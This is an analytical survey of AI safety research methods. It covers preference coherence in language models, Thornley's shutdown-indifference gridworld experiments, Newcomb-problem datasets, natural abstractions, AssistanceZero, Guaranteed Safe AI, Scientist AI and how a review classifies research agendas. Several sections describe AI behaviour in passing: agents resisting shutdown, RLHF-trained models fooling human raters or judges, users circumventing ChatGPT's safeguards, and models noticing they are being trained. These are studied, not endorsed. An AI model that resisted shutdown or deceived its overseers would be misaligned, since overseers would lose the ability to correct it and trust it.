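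This result doesn't directly refute the utilities in *Utility Engineering*, because *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have averages of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. By the formula above, A should beat B 84% of the time but beat C only 75% of the time. These percentages break the rule even though the averages give a single ranking. A true cycle like the one with the athlete is harder to explain away, because no choice of variances can produce it.

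Several rankings in a model's answers don't necessarily represent different values. The method fitted some models' answers about city populations best with several rankings, and for one small model, OLMo 3 7B, the effective number was 4.86. Cities have only one correct order by size, so those rankings can't be different values. They may reflect different mistakes, or something about how the model answers questions. In tests on artificial data, the method also became less reliable once there were five rankings to recover.

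*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses economists' tools to draw a similar distinction between responding coherently to the economic content of a choice and being unaffected by features that shouldn't matter. A model could rank risky investments sensibly and still be influenced by the label on each option.

### Do models act on their preferences?

A ranking is more worrying if it guides what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first repeated the utility measurements with seven models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. This doesn't contradict Chawla and colleagues, because a single ranking can predict most choices and still fail a more sensitive test of the exact probabilities.

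Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promise.

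If the rankings worked as incentives, the first version should have won clearly more than half the time. It won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models were capable of doing better, since their responses won 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of the competition and urged a good performance. They also did worse when success would fund something harmful, so they took some account of what the sponsor would pay for. Perhaps they didn't believe the sponsor was real, or perhaps a preference can affect which task a model chooses without affecting how well it does the task. Still, the experiment is good evidence that one can't infer a goal from a coherent set of choices alone.

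### Agents without a preference about when they are shut down

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Researchers at MIRI drew attention to this problem in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving up completeness, the rule that an agent must either prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. He would train agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens from an agent's start to its shutdown.

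Someone can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Suppose somebody can't decide between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea. If they were indifferent, a one-dollar discount on the mountains would make them choose the mountains. Most people would still be undecided, because the two holidays are good in ways that are hard to compare. Thornley wants agents to lack a preference in this way between longer and shorter trajectories, so that a small gain wouldn't lead them to prefer one length and give something up to bring it about. They should still prefer a better trajectory to a worse one of the same length.

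In 2024, Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues tried this with simple agents in gridworlds, small maps of squares that they crossed one step at a time. The agents collected coins of different values and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The reward depended on the share they collected of the coins available before shutdown, so delaying shutdown didn't automatically earn more. The researchers also reduced the reward for a run length that the agent had already chosen often in the same series.

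A simplified version shows why this favours random choice. Suppose an agent makes four runs and always collects all the coins. Each run earns a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier run of the same length. An agent that always chooses the long trajectory earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't deliberately alternate. But if it chooses each length with a probability of one half, its expected reward is about 3.71.

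The trained agents learned to choose between the lengths nearly evenly and to collect coins effectively whichever length they chose. Agents rewarded only for coins also learned to collect them well, but didn't learn to choose at random.

The researchers rewarded the behaviour they then measured, which is the obvious objection to the experiment. Their agents had no neural network and learned a separate set of choices for each small gridworld, so the experiment couldn't establish whether the behaviour would carry over to new situations. An agent could also choose at random to get the highest reward over the whole series. That agent would have ordinary, complete preferences, and we couldn't infer from its random choices that it would leave its off switch alone.

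The proposal may also conflict with the work on utilities. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models make more decisive choices, which they interpret as preferences becoming more complete. If they are right, training an advanced model to lack preferences might mean working against that trend. But a forced choice can't easily distinguish a model that lacks a preference from one that is indifferent, since both may pick each option about half the time. To tell them apart, one would have to improve one option slightly and ask again.

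The same paper also has a section on corrigibility. The researchers described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, and found that larger models gave lower utility to the more drastic reversals. This experiment is about changing a model's values, so it doesn't test Thornley's proposal.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) contains a more relevant test. A language model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown, rated from 0 to 10 in the prompt. If a model gave up the third point more often as the rating rose, it would be acting as though longer shutdowns were worse. That result would not show whether the model would act the same way outside a game in which all it does is pick a digit.

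### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Because the contents are fixed, taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone, yet people who take only the closed box usually end up much richer.

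Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is evidence that it contains the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, while people who take both receive $11,000. The prisoner's dilemma between identical programs has the same structure, with the other program as the predictor.

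In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a dataset of questions about problems like this. They argued that AI systems will often face such problems, because they may have to deal with copies of themselves or with other systems that reason similarly. Some questions, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case, have an answer that all decision theorists accept. Others ask what one should do where the theories disagree.

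Oesterheld and colleagues found that models differed considerably in which decision theory they favoured. A model that favoured one theory on some questions tended to favour it on others. Models that did better on the questions with accepted answers leaned more towards evidential decision theory.

Better reasoning may not be why the more capable models favour evidential decision theory. They may have read more of the philosophical debate, or seen more discussions by people who take one box. Newcomb's problem is famous, so a model may be repeating a familiar opinion rather than working out an answer. The questions also measure what a model says about a decision, which may not match how it acts. The choices that Zhou and Ackerman recorded didn't carry over to the quality of the models' work.

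### Do different learners find the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, holds that many different learners in the same world will come to use the same high-level concepts. For example, a box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone outside it can predict most of what matters to them from its temperature, pressure and volume. If the structure of the world makes certain summaries especially useful, a person and an AI might both find them, however the AI was built. That would make it easier to find a human concept inside the AI and direct the AI towards it.

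In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. To compare two networks, they took a set of items and found each item's nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the items represented most similarly to it. They then measured how much the two lists of neighbours overlapped.

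For pictures and their captions, more capable language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If each list has ten neighbours out of about 1,000 items, two unrelated networks would agree on about 1% of them by chance. A score of 0.16 would then be far above chance, though most of the neighbours would still be different.

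Two networks can become similar for reasons other than the structure of the natural world. They may have learned from overlapping data, which reflects people's choices about what to photograph and how to describe it. They also have similar designs and use the same kind of training. In one forum discussion, a supporter of the hypothesis pointed to an experiment in which networks still resembled each other on data unlike their training data. A critic replied that the post presenting the experiment didn't explain how its author had generated the data or how the comparison worked, and that a table of correlations was not enough.

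The same critic pointed out that in 1600 nobody had a correct formal concept of pressure, temperature or entropy, although human brains were essentially the same as they are now. This is a good argument against the claim that every intelligent being will use these concepts, but a weaker one against the claim that anyone who studies gases for long enough will arrive at them, since people did so within a few centuries.

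Comparing which items two networks place close together is also only an indirect measure of whether they share concepts. Both could place pictures of dogs close together while using different features to recognise them. Wentworth's hypothesis is about which information a learner keeps, and a similarity score doesn't identify that information.

### Altair's view that experiments wouldn't help him

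Most of these experiments came from people outside agent foundations, and some researchers in the field see little use for such work in their own research. *Agent foundations* (Alex_Altair, 2025) describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians can study any axioms they like, but Altair wants to understand agents, which are real. Scientists usually start with a phenomenon they can observe, but the powerful agents that worry him don't exist, and building one to experiment on would be far too dangerous.

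He doesn't think existing AI models are a useful substitute, because they don't show the phenomenon he wants to explain. He also doesn't think he lacks data, because he has lived among agents for decades. He thinks the answers already follow from what people know, just as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms.

Altair compares his work to the theory of computation. He thinks people in the 19th century, when Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer, could have worked out what computation is without knowing about transistors. Researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

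Altair also claimed, without much confidence, that Alan Turing developed his theory in order to build better computers. Commenters pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics that David Hilbert had posed. That makes Turing a worse example of someone who did mathematics for a practical purpose, but his theory did come before the machines.

An anonymous commenter disagreed with the post, arguing that people and current AI models are both at least partly agents, and that the models are easy to experiment on. If a theory of agency can't explain anything about either, the commenter saw no clear reason to trust it about the first powerful AI, which may be just as messy. The commenter added that computation may be a misleading example, because it turned out to have an unusually neat theory, while many other things that people understand intuitively have never had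 one.

Another commenter, aysja, answered by listing concepts that people reached largely by thinking, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. Aysja responded to the objection that we remember only the successes by saying that most experiments come to nothing too. The critic accepted that thinking is necessary, but pointed out that scientists then checked such theories against the world and discarded the bad ones.

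Altair thought the critic had read too much into his position. He had used "experiments" to mean things like running code on a neural network, not every kind of contact with reality. He constantly worries whether his assumptions match the world, and once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for ways to apply it. After more than three years he still had no such theory, and he said it could take a few more years.

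Nate Showell complained that agent foundations makes no testable predictions about current or near-future systems, and compared it to string theory, whose distinctive predictions are extremely hard to test. Altair replied that he was trying to build a theory that would make such predictions. Showell said he would like to see them, and that the persistent failure to connect idealised models to real systems made him doubt that the models were relevant.

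Altair's reply seems to conflict with his post. If current models don't display the phenomenon, it is hard to see what a theory of it would predict about them. Perhaps a finished theory would explain to what extent any system, including a chatbot, is an agent, even though studying chatbots doesn't help to find the theory. That position is consistent, but it gives other people no way to check his progress until he has finished.

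Cole Wyeth offered a small example of the missing connection, a prediction about existing networks that came from a theory of ideal learners. Solomonoff induction is an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Nobody can run it exactly. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at predicting data from this ideal distribution without any extra training, and he reported that they apparently do. He called the link "very loose" and said he was working on a better example.

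Mateusz Bagiński, who was more sympathetic to the post, thought it was too early to know whether agency would resemble computation. It might turn out more like biology, where somebody notices a pattern and others explain it later. He mentioned Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's size to how much energy it uses. Biologists had the measurements long before they could derive the law from how bodies distribute resources. If agency is like that, researchers who avoid experiments may miss the facts they most need to explain.

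### What would a negative result have counted against?

Suppose a theory claims that every agent of a certain kind has some property. A single agent of that kind without the property would refute the theory, but finding the property in a thousand language models would not show whether agents with a different design have it. So a test on current models could teach us more about an architecture-neutral idea if the idea fails than if it passes.

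But the failure counts against the theory only if current models are the kind of agent it describes. Unless the theory specifies beforehand whether they are, its supporters can always reply that the models aren't agents yet. So for each experiment, one can ask whether a negative result would have been evidence against the idea itself or only shown that the idea doesn't fit current models.

Experiments can test some ideas about coherent preferences but not others. It is a theorem that complete and transitive preferences over a finite list can be represented by a utility function, and this would still hold if Mazeika and colleagues had found as many preference cycles in large models as in small ones. But the separate prediction that agents become more coherent as they become more capable would have lost support. That prediction is about a trend, so it can be tested before anyone builds a powerful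 agent. Even after such a result, a defender could still argue that nobody exploits chatbots' preference cycles, so there has been no pressure to eliminate them.

Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gave a negative result. The result is evidence against the view that the preferences people measure in today's models are goals the models work towards. It is only weak evidence against the general idea that an agent with goals will act on them, since one can conclude instead that these models don't have those goals.

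Thornley's proposal was more open to refutation by experiment. It claims that a certain reward will teach agents to choose at random between lengths while still doing their task well. If that had failed in a tiny gridworld, with no neural network to complicate matters, it would have been a serious problem for the method itself. The proposal also claims that an agent without preferences between lengths won't resist shutdown. This second claim rests on an argument, and the gridworld agents could not have refuted it.

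A language model's answers can't count against causal or evidential decision theory, because both theories are about what an agent should do. If every model took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, philosophers could still say that every model was wrong. We can learn only about the models from such results, which is what Oesterheld and colleagues set out to do. That knowledge matters if copies of a model have to cooperate, whichever theory is correct.

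The natural abstraction hypothesis is the most open to refutation, because it covers a wide range of learners, plainly including neural networks. Two networks that predicted the same part of the world equally well using unrelated concepts would be a counterexample, and nobody could dismiss it by saying that the networks weren't agents. In practice, though, researchers have no agreed way to read a concept out of a network, so a supporter could blame a low similarity score on the measure.

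## What does research on new AI designs look like, and is any of it experimental?

Researchers have run experiments on new AI designs, proved theorems about them and argued for them informally. Experiments are usually the hardest to do, because somebody first has to build at least a small working version of the design.

### MIRI's research lines of 2017

In 2017, MIRI continued its work on agent foundations and also took on projects with "a much greater reliance on hands-on programming work", according to its review of the year. Soares (2018) described three themes in *2018 Update*. The most ambitious was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", which would replace gradient descent and be transparent from the start. Another was to find parts of thinking that people could recognise as thinking when they looked inside the machine, without returning to the hand-written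 rules of early AI. The third was to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment.

The researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. They were not trying to compete with existing machine learning, and Soares said their algorithms would not classify images any time soon. He judged the work by whether it made the researchers less confused. He wrote that, for the time being, outsiders would have to assess this mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

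MIRI disclosed these themes but almost none of the technical details. Soares gave several reasons, including that the same insights might help people build more powerful AI and that researchers thought more freely when they knew they wouldn't have to publish. He expected the secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, such as making it harder for donors to tell whether the work was worth supporting.

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to different experiments.

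Bensinger had wondered where experiments like these belong. They belong under new designs and experiment on the grid, but no findings from them are public. The failure is some evidence that replacing gradient descent is hard, since capable people spent more than three years on it, but the evidence is weak because nobody outside MIRI can tell what they tried.

### AssistanceZero

The results of AssistanceZero, by contrast, are public. AssistanceZero trains an AI assistant to play an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal that determines it. The assistant has to infer that goal from what the person does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people approve of, so the model can get more reward by fooling them. In an assistance game, fooling the person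 doesn't increase the reward, because the reward depends on the person's real goal.

Researchers had studied assistance games since at least 2014, but only in very simple settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a simplified version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. Each correct change to a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. If the assistant thinks a block has a probability *p* of being right, placing it earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so it should usually wait until *p* is above one half. Once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out fairly safely, but it needs to know much more before adding decorations.

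Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next. AssistanceZero then uses those predictions to search through possible moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. In one test, the best version of PPO built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

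The assistant practised with a simulated person. To create it, the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, trained a network to imitate them and added some planning. They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by imitation, which corresponds to an early stage in the training of most chatbots. 16 real people also built houses with each assistant and with a human expert.

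| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness, rated by real people (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that the assistant often removed similar blocks after they removed one or two wrong ones.

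The comparison is less decisive than it looks in the table. The imitating assistant was trained on 10,000 simulated games without an assistant, and then had only nine sessions of expert help to copy. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people find it hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left. They also measured helpfulness but not honesty, so the claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive still rests on the argument about rewards.

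That argument holds only if the reward reflects the real goal. In Minecraft the computer has the blueprint, but no blueprint exists for most of what people want from a chatbot. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest giving a second language model a written description of the task and having it judge the result. The assistant could then gain reward by fooling the judge, although the researchers hope this would be harder than fooling a person who doesn't have the description.

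### Guaranteed Safe AI

Proof is central to Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of proposals that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Each proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least puts a bound on the probability that it fails to.

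For example, suppose an AI controls the valve on a water tank. In the world model, at most 5 units of water flow in each hour, and an open valve lets out 8. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100. The verifier checks a rule that whenever the level is 90 or more, the valve must be open for the next hour. Starting from just below 90, the water can rise to just below 95, but then the valve opens and the level falls by at least 3 in the next hour, so it never exceeds 100. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as something forces it to obey the rule.

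Dalrymple and colleagues want this kind of guarantee because testing can miss failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the rate is now below 0.4% per decade, an improvement they attribute to better theory.

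The main objection is that the proof covers only the world model, which may not match the world. If a storm brings 20 units of water in an hour, the tank overflows even though every step of the proof is correct. A verifier can't detect this mistake because it can only check against the model. Describing a tank is also far easier than describing how millions of people will respond to an AI's advice. The specification may be wrong too, since, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once.

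Under their definition, developers should overestimate possible effects in the world model where feasible. The tank's designers could allow for 20 units an hour, but they would then have to keep the tank emptier or fit a larger valve. For an AI that gives advice, a sufficiently cautious model might rule out almost everything useful.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents should learn their world models from experience, in a form that people can analyse mathematically. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error in a learned model. This would make the approach more practical, but the guarantee would then depend partly on experimental measurements.

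### Brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI is mainly conceptual, although it draws heavily on neuroscience. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts from 2022, he asks how to make AGI safe if somebody builds it on the same learning principles as the human brain. He divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, acquires nearly all its knowledge during a person's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger. The developers of a brain-like AGI would have to design a substitute for the innate part, so Byrnes wants to find out how that part produces compassion and other social instincts in people.

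One of Byrnes's examples is an experiment on rats that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013. The rats learned that a lever came with a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they kept away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had never enjoyed the salty water. Byrnes thinks the learned part of the brain predicted the taste of salt, and the innate part gave that prediction a positive value because the body now needed salt.

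The experiment supports a claim about rats, and Byrnes needs further arguments to draw conclusions about AGI from it. A critic could accept the result and still doubt that anyone will build AGI this way. The main claims about AI safety are therefore conceptual, even though Shimi classed one of Byrnes's neuroscience posts as applied research.

Byrnes works on brain-like AGI because he thinks people may well build it and he wants to be ready, though he doesn't recommend it as a safer design. Christiano gave much the same reason for working on prosaic AGI.

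### Scientist AI

Research on Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI has moved from informal argument to proof, and is beginning to move towards experiment. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues argued that companies were building AI agents that might deceive people or try to preserve themselves. They proposed a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It could help scientists and check the actions of other AI systems.

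*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this into mathematics. The system it describes learns from text in which most statements of the form "X is true" have been rewritten as "somebody wrote that X is true". It then has to estimate how likely X is, given everything people have written and measured. A model that imitates text might pick up a writer's wish to survive, but this one should treat that wish as a fact about the writer that needs explaining. Training never rewards the system for what happens after it answers.

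A separate guardrail uses the predictor to decide whether to release each answer. It compares the log-odds of a specified harm with and without the answer, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the probability of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 0.2% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.69. A guardrail that allows a rise of at most 0.5 would withhold that answer.

The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the harm too much even with the guardrail in place. Group all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal predictions. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. After training, the share in each group is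 at most *C* × *R*, so the overall chance of a dangerous predictor is also at most *C* × *R*. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, that chance is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the bound is 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

The proof takes only a few lines, and its result depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many wrong answers that all fit the same plan. If a plan needed 40 errors in particular directions, and each error was as likely to go one way as the other, only about one predictor in a trillion would make all of them. But a network's errors may not be independent, since one learned feature could affect all 40 answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that training doesn't directly favor such a feature, which is a plausible argument about how training works but not part of the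 proof.

The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues list what the method for relabelling text must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's organisation LawZero, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. LawZero lists an experiment in which researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, at one sentence of a text. The models could often tell which sentence it was. That is relevant to whether a model might notice it is being trained, but it doesn't test the new design. LawZero lists no experiment on a trained Scientist AI.

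### How much has to change before a design is new?

Laidlaw and colleagues call assistance games an alternative paradigm for training AI assistants. But AssistanceZero falls within the current paradigm as this report defines it, because it is a neural network trained by gradient descent and requires no new idea of how intelligence works. Laidlaw and colleagues changed the objective, which is now a goal that the assistant can't see.

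In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, which learn to predict text like ordinary language models but have nearly all of their weights forced to zero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, so its role is easier to follow. For example, the researchers traced how a model that writes Python code closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The parts of the network responsible for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. However, sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match an ordinary model's abilities.

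Sparse transformers are also within the current paradigm, but like MIRI's 2017 projects, they were meant to be understandable from the start. A map based only on whether a design is new would place them far from MIRI's projects and in the same category as any other language model.

The grid's rule for rows doesn't settle these cases either. The claims about AssistanceZero depend on training a neural network, which suggests the current paradigm, but also on developers adopting a different objective, which suggests a new design. It would be more informative to record which of these a proposal changes: the objective (what the system is meant to achieve or predict), the training (the data and the procedure that adjusts the system), the structure (how its internal parts fit together), or the whole system (including any separate components that check or limit what the learned part does).

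| Proposal | Objective | Training | Structure | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 lines | Not disclosed | Replace gradient descent | More transparent parts | Not disclosed |
| AssistanceZero | A goal only the person knows | Practice with a simulated person | Ordinary network with extra predictions | Search through moves, which is optional after training |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Open | Open | Open | Add a world model, specification and verifier |
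| Brain-like AGI | Innate drives that developers design | Learning rules like the brain's | Separate learned and innate parts | Open |
| Scientist AI | Honest probabilities | Relabelled text, with no reward for consequences | Mostly open | Add a guardrail |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Unchanged | Set most weights to zero | Few connections | Unchanged |

Some entries are debatable. Setting weights to zero is a step in training, but its purpose is to change the model's structure. "Whole system" could also cover an ordinary chatbot with a filter on its answers, so a map should briefly describe each change as well as categorize it.

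Describing what each design changes is useful because people want new designs for different reasons. Someone who thinks the danger comes from rewarding approval would be interested in AssistanceZero and Scientist AI, although neither requires abandoning neural networks. Someone who thinks gradient descent produces minds that nobody can understand would not find either very reassuring, and might look first at MIRI's 2017 lines of research. A description of what a design changes would also stay accurate if companies adopted it, whereas the label "new" would not.

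## How do the merged labels distort maps of the field?

People are most tempted to use short labels when they have to sort hundreds of papers and have no time to describe what each one assumes. For example, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), by the research consultancy Arb Research, sorts about 800 links, mostly to papers and blog posts, into about 70 research agendas. An agenda is a group of papers and people with a shared aim or method. It can be one team's project or the combined work of hundreds of engineers with no leader.

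### How the reviewers sorted the research

The review covers the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. They added everything by about 120 safety researchers and a year of posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, reports 3,300 candidate links. A language model filtered these and suggested an agenda for each, then people went through the results and reclassified them by hand.

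The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and weren't specialists in most of the subjects. They asked ten friends to read the draft and 50 researchers to look over the parts they knew best.

This way of searching could easily miss a mathematician who proves a theorem about neural networks without mentioning alignment. The reviewers also admit that they mostly capture work that people can already write a paper about, so early conceptual work is probably underrepresented.

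They drew up a tree of categories themselves, based on the previous year's list, their own knowledge and the first papers they had collected. Later they tried having a language model update the categories to fit the papers, but the results weren't very good. The tree's seven research branches divide the field in several ways at once:

| Branch | What puts research there |
|---|---|
| Black-box safety | Researchers study or change a model's behaviour |
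| White-box safety | Researchers look inside the model |
| Safety by construction | The solution is a system with built-in assurances |
| Make AI solve it | The solution uses AI to supervise or explain AI |
| Theory | The aim is a general scientific understanding |
| Multi-agent first | The problem involves several agents or a whole society |
| Evals | The product is a test |

Each category is reasonable, but a piece of research can belong in several. A theorem about debate, for example, is both theory and work on using AI to supervise AI. In the 2024 edition the main split was between "control" and "understanding", so an agenda could change branches between editions even if the work itself stayed the same.

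Arb Research describes the Theory branch as research that will help people understand and control "current and future AI systems", and doesn't claim that the branch is only about ideal agents. The distortions appear when a reader assumes that "Theory" means foundational mathematics and that everything else is experiments on existing models.

The review uses "prosaic alignment" narrowly in one place, as a cross-reference under a single agenda on guiding a model's weights during its first stage of training. In Christiano's original sense, the term would cover most of the map.

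### Placing 17 agendas on the grid

The table below places all nine agendas in the Theory branch and eight from other branches on the three-by-three grid of architecture and method, to show how far wrong that reader would go.

Research on tiling agents covers how an agent could modify itself without losing its goals. High-actuation spaces is an attempt to describe a system's goals without referring to the hardware or software that carries them out. Researchers working on asymptotic guarantees try to prove that a safety process would succeed given enough data, training time and network capacity. Behaviour alignment theory makes formal predictions about powerful agents, such as when they would seek power. The learning-theoretic agenda, led by Vanessa Kosoy, aims at a mathematical theory of learning agents. Researchers who study learning dynamics look for structures that form in a network during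 training, often using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics.

The codings follow each agenda's description and listed outputs. Where an agenda uses several methods, the main one comes first.

| Agenda | Branch | Listed outputs | Architecture | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Theory | 10 | Neutral | Conceptual, proof |
| Tiling agents | Theory | 4 | Neutral | Proof, conceptual |
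| High-actuation spaces | Theory | 7 | Neutral | Conceptual |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Theory | 4 | Current paradigm | Proof, conceptual |
| Heuristic explanations | Theory | 5 | Current paradigm | Proof, conceptual, experiment |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Theory | 10 | Neutral | Proof, conceptual |
| Other corrigibility | Theory | 9 | Neutral | Conceptual, proof |
| Natural abstractions | Theory | 10 | Neutral | Proof, conceptual, experiment |
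| Learning-theoretic agenda | Theory | 6 | Neutral | Proof |
| Learning dynamics | White-box | 14 | Current paradigm | Experiment, proof |
| Representation geometry | White-box | 13 | Current paradigm | Experiment, proof |
| Model values | Black-box | 14 | Current paradigm | Experiment |
| Assistance games | Black-box | 5 | Current paradigm | Experiment, proof |
| Debate | Make AI solve it | 6 | Neutral | Proof, experiment |
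| Guaranteed Safe AI | Safety by construction | 5 | New design | Proof, experiment |
| Scientist AI | Safety by construction | 2 | New design | Conceptual |
| Brain-like AGI | Safety by construction | 6 | New design | Conceptual |

Most of the Theory branch fits the usual picture of theory. Seven of its nine agendas are architecture-neutral and account for 56 of its 65 listed outputs. The other two, heuristic explanations (the review's name for ARC's programme) and asymptotic guarantees, are about the learning systems that companies use now.

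The eight other agendas are included because they looked likely to be exceptions, so they aren't a random sample. Most of the review's remaining agendas are plainly experiments on existing models. The table can show that a type of research exists and where the tree puts it, but not what share of the field it makes up.

### Misfiled agendas

A reader who wants mathematics about neural networks would naturally start with the Theory branch. Five agendas in the table concern the current paradigm and include proofs, but only two of them are in that branch. Learning dynamics and representation geometry are under white-box safety because they are about what happens inside a model. The work by Shai and colleagues on belief states in transformers is there too.

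The clearest case is prover-estimator debate, whose main result is a theorem in complexity theory. Arb Research lists it under two categories, and neither category's labels would lead a reader to expect a proof. One is debate, which Arb Research labels as engineering or "cognitive" work for the worst case. The other, within black-box safety, is "iterative alignment", which it describes as adjusting models by optimising their output and labels as engineering for cases of average difficulty.

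Experimental tests of ideas from agent foundations are just as scattered. Mazeika and colleagues' study of coherent preferences is in black-box safety, under model values. The dataset of Newcomb problems is in the multi-agent branch, among tools for aligning several AIs. The Platonic representation hypothesis is in the Theory branch, under natural abstractions. Someone who reads only the Theory branch could conclude that hardly anyone tests these ideas.

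These placements make sense by the tree's own standards. Mazeika and colleagues studied a model's behaviour, so their paper fits well under black-box safety. The agendas are misfiled only if a reader takes the branches to sort them by architecture or method.

One placement does look like an ordinary mistake. One of the two outputs listed under the Scientist AI agenda is a paper on the pitfalls of "AI Scientist Systems", which carry out research on their own, whereas Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to have no goals. The similar names probably explain the error.

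### Wrong totals

Suppose somebody wants to know how much foundational research the 17 agendas contain. The answer depends on what they count.

| What counts as foundational | Agendas | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the Theory branch | 9 | 65 |
| Research that seeks missing basic concepts | 5 | 37 |
| Architecture-neutral research | 8 | 62 |
| Architecture-neutral research and new designs | 11 | 75 |
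| Research that relies mainly on proof | 8 | 50 |
| Research that relies mainly on proof or conceptual work | 13 | 84 |

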